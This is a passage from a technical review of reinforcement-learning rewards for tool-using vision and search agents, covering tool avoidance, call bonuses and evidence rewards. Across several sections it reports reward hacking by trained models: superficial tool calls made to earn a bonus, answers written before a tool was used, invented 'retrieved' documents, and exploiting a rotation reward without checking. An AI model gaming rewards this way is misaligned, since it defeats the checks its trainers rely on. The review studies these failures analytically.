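By contrast, in *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that became more accurate while it gave up its tool for looking at images. They started from Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in photographs. The reward depended only on the answer.

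The share of rollouts that included a zoom fell from about 20% to about 2% by step 80. Accuracy rose to 59.2% on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions about objects' height, location, orientation and relations to each other. The original Mini-o3 scored 54.5%. Kim and colleagues call the decline "tool-use collapse", but it counts as tool avoidance here because the answers stayed well formed.

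A hidden length penalty is unlikely to explain the decline in tool use, because when a rollout ran out of turns, Kim and colleagues excluded it from the update instead of scoring it as a failure. The tool-use rate also fell, from about 40% to nearly zero, when they trained on a larger set of 6,000 questions.

Kim and colleagues then trained the same starting model without letting it zoom in training or testing. It scored 58.1%, 1.1 points below the agent that had been free to zoom and had mostly stopped. They conclude that the early zooms acted as scaffolding, which helps the model learn to read the whole image and can later be removed.

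If that is right, more varied zooming early in training should produce a better model, even if the zooming still fades. To test this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards high entropy. A fixed weight on this term either had no effect or led to garbled output, so they used one that responds to the current entropy:

weight = 0.03 × max(0.9 − entropy, 0)

The weight is 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and zero at an entropy of 0.9 or above. The table gives accuracy on 3DSRBench with and without this term.

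| | Ordinary training | With the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming allowed | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| Zooming banned | 58.1% | 57.8% |

The best model reached 62.9% accuracy but used its tool in only about 3% of rollouts by the end of training. When Kim and colleagues switched the entropy term off after step 60, the model still reached 62.5%, so most of the benefit came early in training. A bonus for zooming raised the tool-use rate to 100% but improved accuracy only a little.

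The entropy term made the zooming more varied. At step 40, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per training question and measured how much the zoomed-in regions overlapped (the shared area divided by the combined area). The average overlap was 0.494 with the term and 0.554 without it. On a question about whether a man was facing a dressing room or a baby, the model trained without the term zoomed in mostly on the man's upper body, while the model trained with it also zoomed in on the stroller.

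### How much a gap of 1.1 points can bear

The scaffolding argument began with the 1.1-point difference in accuracy between the agent that stopped zooming and the agent that never could zoom. If each agent had answered each of the 5,250 questions once and the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.96 points, so a 1.1-point difference could easily arise by chance. The actual standard error is smaller because Kim and colleagues averaged eight answers per question and tested both agents on the same questions.

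Differences between training runs are a bigger worry. Reinforcement learning samples rollouts at random, so repeating a run with another random seed gives a somewhat different model. Kim and colleagues report one accuracy for each condition and no spread across repeated runs. They also scored the answers using a model that identified the option selected in each response. When people checked 384 of its decisions, they disagreed with 4.4%. Such errors largely cancel out in the comparison if they affect both agents equally, but the check didn't include the agent with the ban.

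Mini-o3 had learned to zoom before any of these runs began, so the ban removed only the last stage of that agent's experience with the tool. The 1.1 points therefore don't measure what a model would lose by never having had the tool.

The second column of the table is better evidence. With the entropy term, the agent that could zoom finished 5.1 points ahead of the one that couldn't, although it rarely zoomed by then. The entropy term alone can't easily explain this gap, because it didn't help the agent that couldn't zoom. In a repeat on medical images with a wider range of tools, the agent trained with the entropy term also did better, scoring 48.78% against 46.34% without it, while tool use declined. That repeat had no run with tools banned, so it supports the value of varied exploration but doesn't test whether the benefit came from the tools.

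The agent was practising the task throughout, and practice could have raised its accuracy whether or not it zoomed, so these results don't show that giving up the tool improved its answers. To find out, researchers have to test the same model with and without the tool.

### Gains from the tool and gains in the model

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* made that comparison during the training of two models that could crop and enlarge part of an image. Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL had some. Both trained on about 15,000 examples with an outcome-only reward. Every 80 updates, the researchers tested them with and without the tool on six sets of questions about fine visual detail.

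The change in accuracy with the tool then splits into two parts:

change with tool = change without tool + change in the tool's net effect

The net effect is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it. When it is positive, the model would lose that much accuracy by giving up the tool.

| Model | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Tool's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | −6.4 → +2.0 points |
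| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.3 → +4.9 points |

Most of the improvement came from the models getting better at answering without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL gained 15 points without the tool and 23 with it, so the change in the tool's effect accounts for about 8 of the 23 points. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool came to help it less.

Adding up the size of both changes over the whole of training gives the tool a share of 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. This measure counts increases and decreases alike, and the Qwen3-VL figure reflects a decrease in the tool's contribution.

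When Qwen2.5-VL could answer a question without the tool, using the tool made its answer wrong 39.8% of the time at first and 4.4% at the end. On questions it couldn't answer alone, the tool's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, well within the margin of error. For Qwen3-VL, that rate fell from 41.1% to 36.6%. As a model improves, the questions it still can't answer alone get harder, which holds this rate down. Tool calls became much more successful on the questions the models had failed at the start, but the models had since learned to answer many of those without help.

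The study also bears on the scaffolding argument, because it trained both models a second time with no access to the tool and compared the two versions' final accuracy without it. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Neither model clearly benefited from training with the tool. At a typical checkpoint, the two versions of a model differed by 1.8 or 1.9 points, more than the 1.1 points in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The test sets were smaller and noisier than 3DSRBench, but these differences suggest that a gap of about a point can easily arise by chance.

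This study didn't use an entropy term, so it doesn't bear on the larger gap seen with one. But it suggests that banning a tool can itself lower accuracy. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 40.0% when the prompt described the tool but the program blocked it. Kim and colleagues' agent had a whole training run to adapt to its ban, so the harm was probably smaller, but the ban itself could account for some of the 5.1 points.

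Strong performance without the tool also doesn't mean that a model has stopped needing it. Qwen3-VL still finished about 5 points higher with the tool available. The researchers also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed before and after training, and still failed when it could use the tool. The model made no call on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. A call would not always have helped, since in the 99 failures where the model did call the tool, it chose the wrong region 52 times and chose the right region but still answered wrongly 37 times.

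### Why an image differs from a missing fact

Everything in a crop is already in the full image. Zooming makes a detail easier to read, but a model that perceives images better could read it in the original. The exception is an image that the program shrinks before the model receives it, because a full-resolution crop then gives the model detail it didn't have. Training can therefore replace some zooming with better perception.

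Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, did this deliberately. They cut out small regions, each covering less than a tenth of an image, and had strong models write questions and produce consensus answers from the enlarged region alone. They then trained smaller models to answer the same questions from the full image. A box marked the relevant region during training, but at test time the models had no box and no tool. The trained models did better on tests of fine detail than several agents that zoom repeatedly.

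*Thinking Without Images* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. A teacher that can see the enlarged region corrects a model's attempts to reason about what a closer look would show. Training in both studies required the location of the useful region, and the second study covers only zooming, so they don't show that every image tool is replaceable.

A search engine supplies information that the question doesn't contain. If a model's weights don't hold the name of Namibia's second president, the model can't work it out by reasoning. Reinforcement learning may store the answers to some training questions in the weights, but it can't supply facts that were never in the training data. This is why a ban on zooming lowered the score of Kim and colleagues' agent by only about a point, while training without search lowered the Qwen models' scores by 11 to 13 points, and by far more on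 obscure subjects.

Mathematics problems are closer to images in this respect, because the statement of a problem determines its answer. A code interpreter only makes the calculation faster and more reliable. A model that reasons well can therefore still solve many problems after giving up much of its tool use, though it will fail on those where the calculation is too long to do without code.

### Facts that change after training

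A model that answers from memory loses more by not searching as time passes, even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose the model in the first example was right on 60% of questions, and a fifth of those answers then go out of date. Its closed-book accuracy drops to 48%. If its search engine is as good as before, the loss from not using it rises from 17 points to 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.05, or about 24.

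Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, compared models' accuracy with and without web search on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after all the commercial models they tested had been trained. Each question included a "not enough information" option. GPT-5 mini answered 83% correctly with search and 37% without it. Grok 4 Fast also answered 83% correctly with search, but only 24% without it.

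Mistral Small had web search too but used it on only 20% of the questions. It answered 42% correctly, barely more than the 39% it managed without the tool. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Those may have been easier questions, but the result suggests that its search engine wasn't the problem. The figures show that searching so rarely lowered its accuracy, but there is no evidence that an outcome-only reward caused this behavior, and the prompt discouraged searching except for current or obscure facts.

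Mistral Small chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search. An exact-match reward doesn't encourage this, because admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess is sometimes right. A model that learns from this reward to answer from memory is therefore likely to give an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

The usual training and test questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Search-R1 trains models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is years older than the models themselves, and the reference answers never change. The models' memory therefore looks more reliable during training than it will be later.

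A model could avoid the harm by searching whenever a fact might have changed, but it first has to identify those questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that models relied partly on wording to do this. When a question about the news contained a year or a word such as "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without such a cue, their rates fell to between 77% and 82%, and Mistral Small's fell from 34% to 2%. A question about who runs a particular company contains no such cue, but its answer can change at any time.

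## Bonuses for calling the tool

The most direct way to counter tool avoidance is a call bonus, which is extra reward for making a tool call. A large enough bonus keeps a model calling its tool. But the model can earn the bonus with calls that contribute nothing to the answer, so more calls don't always bring better answers.

### Rewarding searches before answers

In March 2025, *R1-Searcher* divided training into two stages and used a call bonus only in the first. In that stage, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for correct formatting, regardless of its answer. A rollout that searched and then answered wrongly could therefore earn 1, while a correct answer from memory earned at most 0.5.

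The first stage was short, using 200 questions from HotpotQA and 150 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 16 rollouts per question. The second stage used 8,148 questions and removed the bonus. The reward was now the token F1 of the answer, minus 2 if the format was wrong. The format rules covered searches as well as answers. For example, the model had to put its queries inside the correct tags, and a rollout failed if the model wrote its own "retrieved" documents without searching. The researchers tightened these rules during development because models had invented documents this way.

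When the researchers left out the first stage, their chat-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters answered directly and never used the search engine. This seems to be tool avoidance, but *R1-Searcher* mentions it as one item in a list of problems that came up during training, and gives no training curve, tool-use rate or accuracy for the run. It reports nothing similar for the Qwen model.

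The format penalty could also explain why the Llama model stopped searching. Suppose a model makes a format error in 10% of the rollouts where it searches and never makes one when it answers directly. Format errors then lower the average reward for searching by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so searching has to raise the average F1 score by more than 0.2 to be worthwhile. The Llama model may therefore have stopped searching even if good searches would have improved its answers.

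The first stage would help under either explanation. It trains the model to write searches correctly, which raises q_T, the success rate when searching. It also makes searching common, so the model has many searches to learn from when the second stage begins and the answer starts to affect the reward. The second stage has no bonus for searching, so the model will keep searching only if that brings more reward than answering from memory.

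### How large a bonus has to be

Later designs give the bonus and the answer reward at the same time. The model in the earlier example answers correctly 30% of the time when it searches and 35% of the time from memory, so without a bonus, training makes it search less.

If every rollout with a search earns a bonus b, searching earns 0.30 + b on average, which is more than the 0.35 from memory if b is greater than 0.05. If the bonus also requires a correct answer, searching earns 0.30 × (1 + b) on average, which is more than 0.35 if b is greater than about 0.17. This bonus has to be larger because the model gets it in only 30% of the rollouts where it searches.

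Three studies of image and video models use different bonuses for tool calls. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest. It trained a model to zoom in on parts of an image and gave a fixed bonus for a correct answer with at least one zoom. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus even when the answer is wrong, but the bonus shrinks as the model uses its tools more often. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models that process images and videos by writing Python, and added 0.1 to the reward for every tool call in a rollout that ended with a correct answer.

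| Design | Bonus for a rollout that uses the tool | Requires a correct answer? | When it closes the gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | λ | Yes | λ is above about 0.17 |
| Su and colleagues | α × max(H − r, 0) | No | α × (H − r) is above 0.05 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.1 × number of calls | Yes | The model makes at least two calls |

In the second row, r is the tool-use rate across one question's rollouts, H is a target rate, and α sets the size of the bonus. Another term subtracts reward when a rollout makes more than a set number of calls.

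With α = 0.5 and H = 0.3, chosen for illustration, this bonus is 0.15 when the model almost never searches and zero when it searches in 30% of rollouts. It equals the gap of 0.05 at a rate of 20%. Below that rate, training makes the model search more, and above it, training makes the model search less. The rate should therefore settle at

H − (q_M − q_T) / α = 0.3 − 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.2

where q_M is the success rate from memory. If the gap were larger than 0.15, even the full bonus would be too small and the model would stop searching. If practice raised q_T above q_M, the model would search more even without a bonus.

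With a bonus of 0.1 per call, one search raises the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.33, which is still less than the model would get by answering from memory. Two searches raise it to 0.36, so the model does better by searching twice than by answering from memory, even if the second search finds nothing new.

### Calls that only collect the bonus

These calculations assume that the model uses its search results. But it can search, ignore the results and answer from memory. If searching doesn't lower its accuracy, the model is still right 35% of the time and also gets the bonus. The table gives the expected reward for each behaviour.

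| Behaviour | No bonus | 0.1 for any search | 0.2 for a correct answer with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Search and use the results | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Search but answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

With either bonus, the pointless search gets the highest reward, and increasing the bonus doesn't change that. A bonus that doesn't require a correct answer adds the same amount to both kinds of search, while one that does adds more to the pointless kind, because those rollouts are correct more often. Zheng and colleagues argue that requiring a correct answer discourages unnecessary calls, but it does so only in rollouts that end in a wrong answer.

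A bonus can still help indirectly, by keeping the model out of the exploration trap. As long as the model keeps searching, some of its searches will be real attempts to find the answer, and it can get better at those. If practice raised their success rate from 30% to 40%, real searches would earn 0.48 with the second bonus, compared with 0.42 for pointless ones. But the model may settle into pointless searches first, and those give it no practice in using results.

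Su and colleagues concluded that the model in one of their training runs was making superficial tool calls to earn the bonus while working out the answer in text. They had first trained it on demonstrations that didn't show how to recover from a mistaken zoom or a badly chosen video frame. During reinforcement learning, it used its tools more often at first, but a growing share of the calls failed. Some rollouts contained tool error messages and still ended with the correct answer.

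*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes an even plainer case, in which an agent trained with a bonus like the one in *DeepEyes* often wrote its answer before it used a tool, so the tool can't have contributed to it. The researchers saw this when they read individual rollouts and don't report how common it was.

### Why a tiny bonus can have a large effect

The break-even sizes above come from average rewards. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so even a tiny bonus can have a large effect.

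Suppose all eight rollouts of an easy question are correct and two of them called the tool. With a bonus of 0.2, those two earn 1.2 and the other six earn 1. The advantages are +1.73 for the two with a call and −0.58 for the six without. With a bonus of 0.002, the advantages would be almost the same, because the bonus is the only difference between the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size.

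The model would learn nothing from this group without a bonus, but with one, GRPO penalises six correct answers for not using the tool. A small bonus matters much less in a group that mixes right and wrong answers, because correctness accounts for most of the differences in reward. The bonus therefore has the strongest effect on questions that the model already answers reliably, where the model least needs the tool. A bonus that doesn't require a correct answer has the same strong effect when every rollout is wrong.

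This may be why bonuses that look small compared with the reward for a correct answer can raise the tool-use rate to 100%.

### Accuracy with and without a bonus

Four studies trained the same starting model with and without a bonus. In the table, the results for Zheng and colleagues are for the version of the bonus that requires a correct answer.

| Study | Tool use without bonus | Tool use with bonus | Test | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
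|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Stopped | Gradually rose | V* | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| | | | HR-Bench 4K | 53.4% | 75.1% |
| | | | HR-Bench 8K | 55.4% | 72.6% |
| Su and colleagues | Fell to 0% | Reached about 80% | Average of four tests | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Fell to about 2% | Reached 100% | 3DSRBench | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* | Often skipped | More frequent | Average of eleven tests | 64.3% | 63.4% |

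The largest gains are on HR-Bench, which asks about small details in very large images, but the bonus's true effect is probably smaller. The same model scored 68.8% on the 4K version before reinforcement learning, and training without the bonus lowered its score to 53.4%. When Zheng and colleagues trained it to reason only in text, it scored 75.4%, as well as the model with the bonus. Giving up the zoom tool therefore can't explain the drop, and something else must have gone wrong in the run without the bonus.

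*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* supports the same conclusion. It reports that the same model, trained on different data without a bonus, averaged about 75% on the two halves of HR-Bench 4K. The 8K version gives better evidence that zooming itself is useful, because the text-only model scored 60.8% there, about 12 points below the model with the bonus.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a bonus that didn't require a correct answer. The model kept zooming, but at a low, steady rate, and it scored 72.1% on the 4K version and 71.8% on the 8K version. When the bonus required a correct answer, the model used the tool more over time and scored slightly higher on both versions. This is some evidence for linking the bonus to correctness, even though the link doesn't prevent pointless calls.

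### A bonus that kept a model practising

The training run by Su and colleagues is the best example of a bonus helping a model out of the exploration trap. Their starting model, trained on demonstrations, used its visual tools in about 55% of rollouts. Without a bonus, the rate fell to zero in 240 steps. With the bonus, it fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 and began to rise around step 200.

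The formula for the settling rate predicts this pattern. At first, calling the tools earned less reward than reasoning in text, and the bonus made up the difference at a moderate rate of use. Once the model used the tools well enough, calling them was worthwhile even without the bonus. Su and colleagues found that the gap in success between rollouts with and without tool use narrowed during training.

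The final model was more accurate on all four tests, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on questions about videos to 3.3 on questions about infographics. Each gain on its own is too small to be certain from a single score per test, especially on V*, where 3.2 points is only about six of the 191 questions.

Despite the bonus, tool use fell from about 20% of rollouts to zero in a run without demonstrations. Su and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of skill with the tools. In terms of the formula, the gap in success rates was probably too large for the bonus to offset.

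### Constant zooming with little gain

Kim and colleagues tested the *DeepEyes* and *Pixel Reasoner* bonuses on questions about object positions. The *DeepEyes* bonus raised the tool-use rate from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than in the run that had mostly stopped zooming.

Even this small gain is doubtful. People who checked the scoring model's decisions disagreed with 6.25% of them in the bonus run and 2.3% in the run without a bonus. That difference is larger than the gain in accuracy.

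The agent with the bonus also did worse on a separate test of depth perception, CV-Bench-3D. It scored 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the agent without the bonus and 77.6% for the starting model. The test has only 1,200 questions, so the 2.2-point gap between the two trained agents could be due to chance, but there is no sign that constant zooming taught the agent anything more general.

At step 40 of training, the agent with the bonus produced roughly three times as many zoomed-in regions per question as the agent without it. But the regions overlapped about as much, with an average overlap of 0.557 compared with 0.554, so the bonus agent was mostly looking at the same places again. Its reasoning before each zoom also became shorter and more repetitive during training.

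The *Pixel Reasoner* bonus had a similar effect, raising the tool-use rate to nearly 100% within 20 steps with only a marginal gain in accuracy. This is surprising because the bonus disappears once the rate reaches its target. Unless the target is close to 100%, the bonus doesn't reward a rate that high, and Kim and colleagues don't identify what else caused it.

When the experiment was repeated on medical images, the *DeepEyes* bonus again led the agent to use its tools almost every time, but accuracy was less than a point higher, at 47.23%.

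These results look less encouraging than those of Su and colleagues, perhaps largely because the tasks differ. Answering a question about a tiny detail in a large image often requires a closer look. Questions about how objects are arranged depend on the whole scene, so the original image is often enough. If the tool adds little, a bonus can only increase the number of calls.

The individual scores behind the last row of the table fit this explanation. On rotated and mirrored documents, where the agent had a tool that could turn the page the right way up, the bonus raised the score from 62.6% to 71.1%. It also raised the score on three other tests but lowered it on the remaining seven, including a drop from 92.2% to 84.3% on one half of HR-Bench 4K.

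*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers reached with a tool call. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL zoomed more often, both on questions it could answer without the tool and on questions it couldn't. The tool corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. On questions the model couldn't answer alone, the success rate of its calls improved only modestly. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which had learned to use the tool before these experiments.

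### Rewarding every call over a long run

A fixed bonus gives a model no reason to make a second call. In Zheng and colleagues' main run, the number of zooms rose until about step 45 and then fell, while accuracy stayed high. The bonus of 0.1 per call also rewards later calls, so it may suit tasks that take several steps.

Zhao and colleagues trained the same image model with and without the bonus. Without it, the average number of tool calls fell quickly and then stayed low. Average accuracy over seven tests was slightly higher without the bonus early in training, but higher with it after step 500. They plot this difference but don't state its size, and they report no repeated runs.

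They found a similar delay when they varied the number of turns the model could take during training. With a limit of four turns, the model did no better than with a limit of two at steps 300 and 400, but by step 600 it scored 1.93 points higher. Learning to combine several calls seems to take time, so a short run could miss the benefit of a bonus.

That doesn't necessarily explain the weaker results elsewhere, because the amount of data in a training step can vary widely. Zheng and colleagues trained for only 80 steps, but each step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 330,000 rollouts. Zhao and colleagues trained for 700 steps with a batch size of 16 and eight rollouts per question, which is only about 90,000 rollouts if the batch size counts questions.

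Rewarding every call also discourages correct solutions that make fewer calls. Suppose four correct rollouts of the same question make one, one, two and four calls. They earn 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the differences from the mean: −0.1, −0.1, 0 and +0.2. Training then makes the two one-call solutions less likely.

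To reduce this effect, Zhao and colleagues generate more groups than they need and keep those whose rewards vary most. These groups usually contain both right and wrong answers. If a group has two wrong rollouts and two correct ones that made one and four calls, the rewards are 0, 0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.625. The correct rollout with one call now gets an advantage of +0.475. This selection greatly reduced the share of correct rollouts with a negative advantage, and leaving it out lowered accuracy early in training.

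Selecting groups this way still rewards pointless calls. The rollout with four calls gets a larger advantage than the one with a single call, whether or not the other three calls helped. The average number of calls rose throughout the main training run, and so did accuracy on V*. The model was probably learning to use several calls well, but some of the increase could be calls that earned the bonus without helping.

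There is less evidence about what a bonus adds for search engines. *DeepDiver* (2025), which also uses an extra reward for searching, reports that reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average number of search rounds from 1.75 to 2.51. For a Pangu model of the same size, the average rose from 1.84 to 2.89, and the test score rose from 30.3 to 38.1. These figures compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so the reward for correct answers could have produced the improvement on its own.

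### Rewarding the right call

A reward can exclude many pointless calls if it depends on what the call achieves. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* does this in a separate first stage, before answers to ordinary questions count. The researchers know where the relevant object is in each training image, so they can score a zoom by how well it covers the object:

score = 2C / (2C + 0.1E + M)

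Here C is the area of the object that the zoom covers, M is the area of the object that it misses and E is the extra area that it includes. A zoom that covers the whole object and nine times as much surrounding area scores 2 / (2 + 0.9), or about 0.69. One that covers half the object and nothing else scores about 0.67, and one that misses the object scores zero. The small weight on extra area lets the model explore without much penalty. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the model made 2.13 calls per question instead of 3.20, and its accuracy on a visual search test was 42.9% instead of 46.3%.

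The second stage, as in *R1-Searcher*, drops the reward for using the tool and rewards accurate answers and correct formatting. The two-stage model averaged 67.8% on the eleven tests, compared with 64.3% for the answer reward alone. When the researchers combined the tool scores and the answer reward in a single stage, the average was 62.3%, and the model often went back to reasoning in text. Each of the two stages lasted 200 steps, so longer training may account for some of the advantage.

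Even this kind of reward can have loopholes. For the rotation tool, the model had to turn an image the right way up and report which version was correct. When the training set also included upright images, the model often named the original image without checking. Trained this way, it made 6.98 calls per question and scored 67.1% on rotated and mirrored documents. After the researchers removed the upright images from the first stage, it made 4.26 calls and scored 79.4%.

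## Rewards for finding evidence

A call bonus rewards a search whether or not it finds anything. With an evidence reward, the model gets extra reward only if the retrieved text contains the information needed for the answer, so it gains nothing by sending a meaningless query. The usual test is string matching, in which a program checks whether the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages.

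The model in the earlier example is right 35% of the time from memory and 30% of the time when it searches and uses the results. The table gives the expected reward for each behaviour, assuming that a sensible query returns text containing the answer 40% of the time.

| Behaviour | No extra reward | 0.2 for any search | 0.2 for finding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
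| Meaningless query, then answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Sensible query, then use the results | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sensible query, then answer from memory | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

With the evidence reward, a model gets no more reward for a meaningless query than for no query, and it gets more for a sensible search than for answering from memory. But a model that finds the evidence and ignores it can still get the highest reward, because the extra 0.2 for finding evidence depends only on what the search returned. An evidence reward can teach a model to write good queries, but only the reward for correct answers can teach it to use the results.

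A model can also earn the reward from memory. If it remembers that Hifikepunye Pohamba was Namibia's second president, it can search for his name and will probably retrieve a passage containing it.

### One stage for searching, one for answering

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering) to correct the skipped, repeated and invalid searches they had found in models rewarded only for correct answers. DeSA uses the same training questions, Wikipedia copy and search engine as Search-R1, and starts from chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters.

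In the first stage, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, and 0 otherwise. The model's own answer doesn't affect the reward. A rollout without a search therefore always gets 0, as if q_M, the success rate from memory, were zero. As long as some searches find the answer, the gradient favours searching.

The second stage starts from the resulting model and rewards only exact match. Answering from memory can earn reward again, but by now the model searches often and fairly well, so searching has a better chance of earning a higher reward.

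The table follows the three-billion-parameter model. Recall here is the share of rollouts whose retrieved text contained the answer.

| | Outcome-only reward | DeSA after stage one | DeSA after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rollouts | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
| Recall | 59.5% | 62.55% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

After the first stage, the model searched better than the outcome-only model but answered worse. The second stage corrected this, and faulty rollouts fell by another half even though the reward no longer covered retrieval. A model trained with the outcome-only reward but without the first stage had many more faults, so the starting point seems to matter.

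Across the seven Search-R1 question sets, the smaller model averaged 0.363 exact match, compared with 0.336 for Search-R1, and the larger one averaged 0.418, compared with 0.396. The gains of 8.0% and 5.6% that Wang and colleagues report are relative. In percentage points, they are 2.7 and 2.2.

The smaller model's gain is less reliable than it looks because more than half of it comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where the score rose from 0.232 to 0.347. Without Bamboogle, the average gain is 1.3 points. The larger model's gain is spread more evenly, with 3.6 to 3.9 points each on NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The Search-R1 averages are identical to scores Jin and colleagues had already published, so they probably don't come from matched runs.

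A better control is a model that Wang and colleagues trained in a single stage, with half the reward for recall and half for exact match. It averaged 0.350, 1.3 points below DeSA. They argue that mixing the two goals makes it hard for the model to learn either.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one of four rollouts finds the evidence and answers correctly, the second finds it but answers wrongly, the third answers correctly from memory, and the fourth finds no evidence and answers wrongly. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore doesn't encourage the search in the second rollout or discourage answering from memory in the third. In DeSA's first stage, the same rollouts would earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both searches would get an advantage of +1. Still, a 1.3-point difference between two single runs is weak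 evidence that separate stages are necessary.

Wang and colleagues also tried two other rewards for the first stage. Subtracting 0.2 for a faulty search reduced faulty rollouts after that stage to 5.09%, but recall lagged during training and the final average was only 0.347. Rewarding the share of retrieved documents that contained the answer gave a final average of 0.354. Results were slightly better on obscure facts and worse on questions that need several linked facts.

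Finding the evidence apparently matters more than avoiding faults such as repeated queries. In Liu and Zhu's comparison of six search agents, repeated queries were associated with missed evidence, but they were no longer associated with wrong answers once the analysis accounted for whether the agent had found the evidence.

The first stage has to be short. Exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall continued to rise. This is the weakness in the last row of the opening table, since a reward for retrieval alone does not train the model to keep answering well. When the second stage began from step 100 or 200 instead of 50, the model took much longer to recover and training was less stable. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend switching just before exact match starts to fall, which requires tracking it during the first stage even though it isn't rewarded.

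### A small reward for wrong answers

Five months earlier, Jin and colleagues had tested an evidence reward in their empirical study of search training and found no consistent benefit. They also used string matching, but added the reward only when the answer was wrong and the rollout was correctly formatted, to give the model some credit for a good query.

For the seven-billion-parameter model, a correct, well-formed answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned 0.5 if its retrieved text contained the evidence and 0.4 if it didn't. For the three-billion-parameter model, wrong answers earned 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

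| Raw Qwen2.5 model | Algorithm | Without evidence reward | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion parameters | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Only the first row shows a large change, with scores falling on all seven question sets. But Jin and colleagues tested either the final model or the last one before training collapsed, so an earlier collapse could also explain a drop this large. The other three changes are no larger than might occur between repeated runs.

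Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome-only reward, because a search that finds the right passage usually leads to a correct answer. They add that string matching may discourage search strategies the model would otherwise have learned.

Jin and colleagues' reward for finding evidence also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. Once the seven-billion-parameter model had found the evidence, a correct answer earned 0.5 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.6 more without the evidence reward. They also tried evidence rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, and accuracy fell as the reward grew. At 0.5, a wrong answer with evidence earned 0.9, so a correct answer added only 0.1.

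This design also does little to reduce tool avoidance. A correct answer earns 1 whether it comes from memory or from a search, so the evidence reward adds something only when a search ends in a wrong answer. In the running example, 70% of searches do. If a fifth of those had found the evidence, a reward of 0.1 would add 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 to the average reward for searching, far less than the gap of 0.05. The experiment couldn't test this, because models trained with this search engine were already searching without the extra reward.

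The two studies differ in too many ways to count as a success and a failed replication.

| | Wang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When evidence earns a reward | In every first-stage rollout | Only when the answer is wrong and the format correct |
| Size of the reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Are searching and answering rewarded separately? | Yes, in two stages | No |
| Starting models | Chat-tuned Qwen2.5 | Raw Qwen2.5 |
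| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO and GRPO |

No experiment changes these factors one at a time. The single-stage run by Wang and colleagues comes closest. It rewarded evidence and answers together and still scored slightly above the published Search-R1 result, which makes it less likely that combining the two rewards always does harm.

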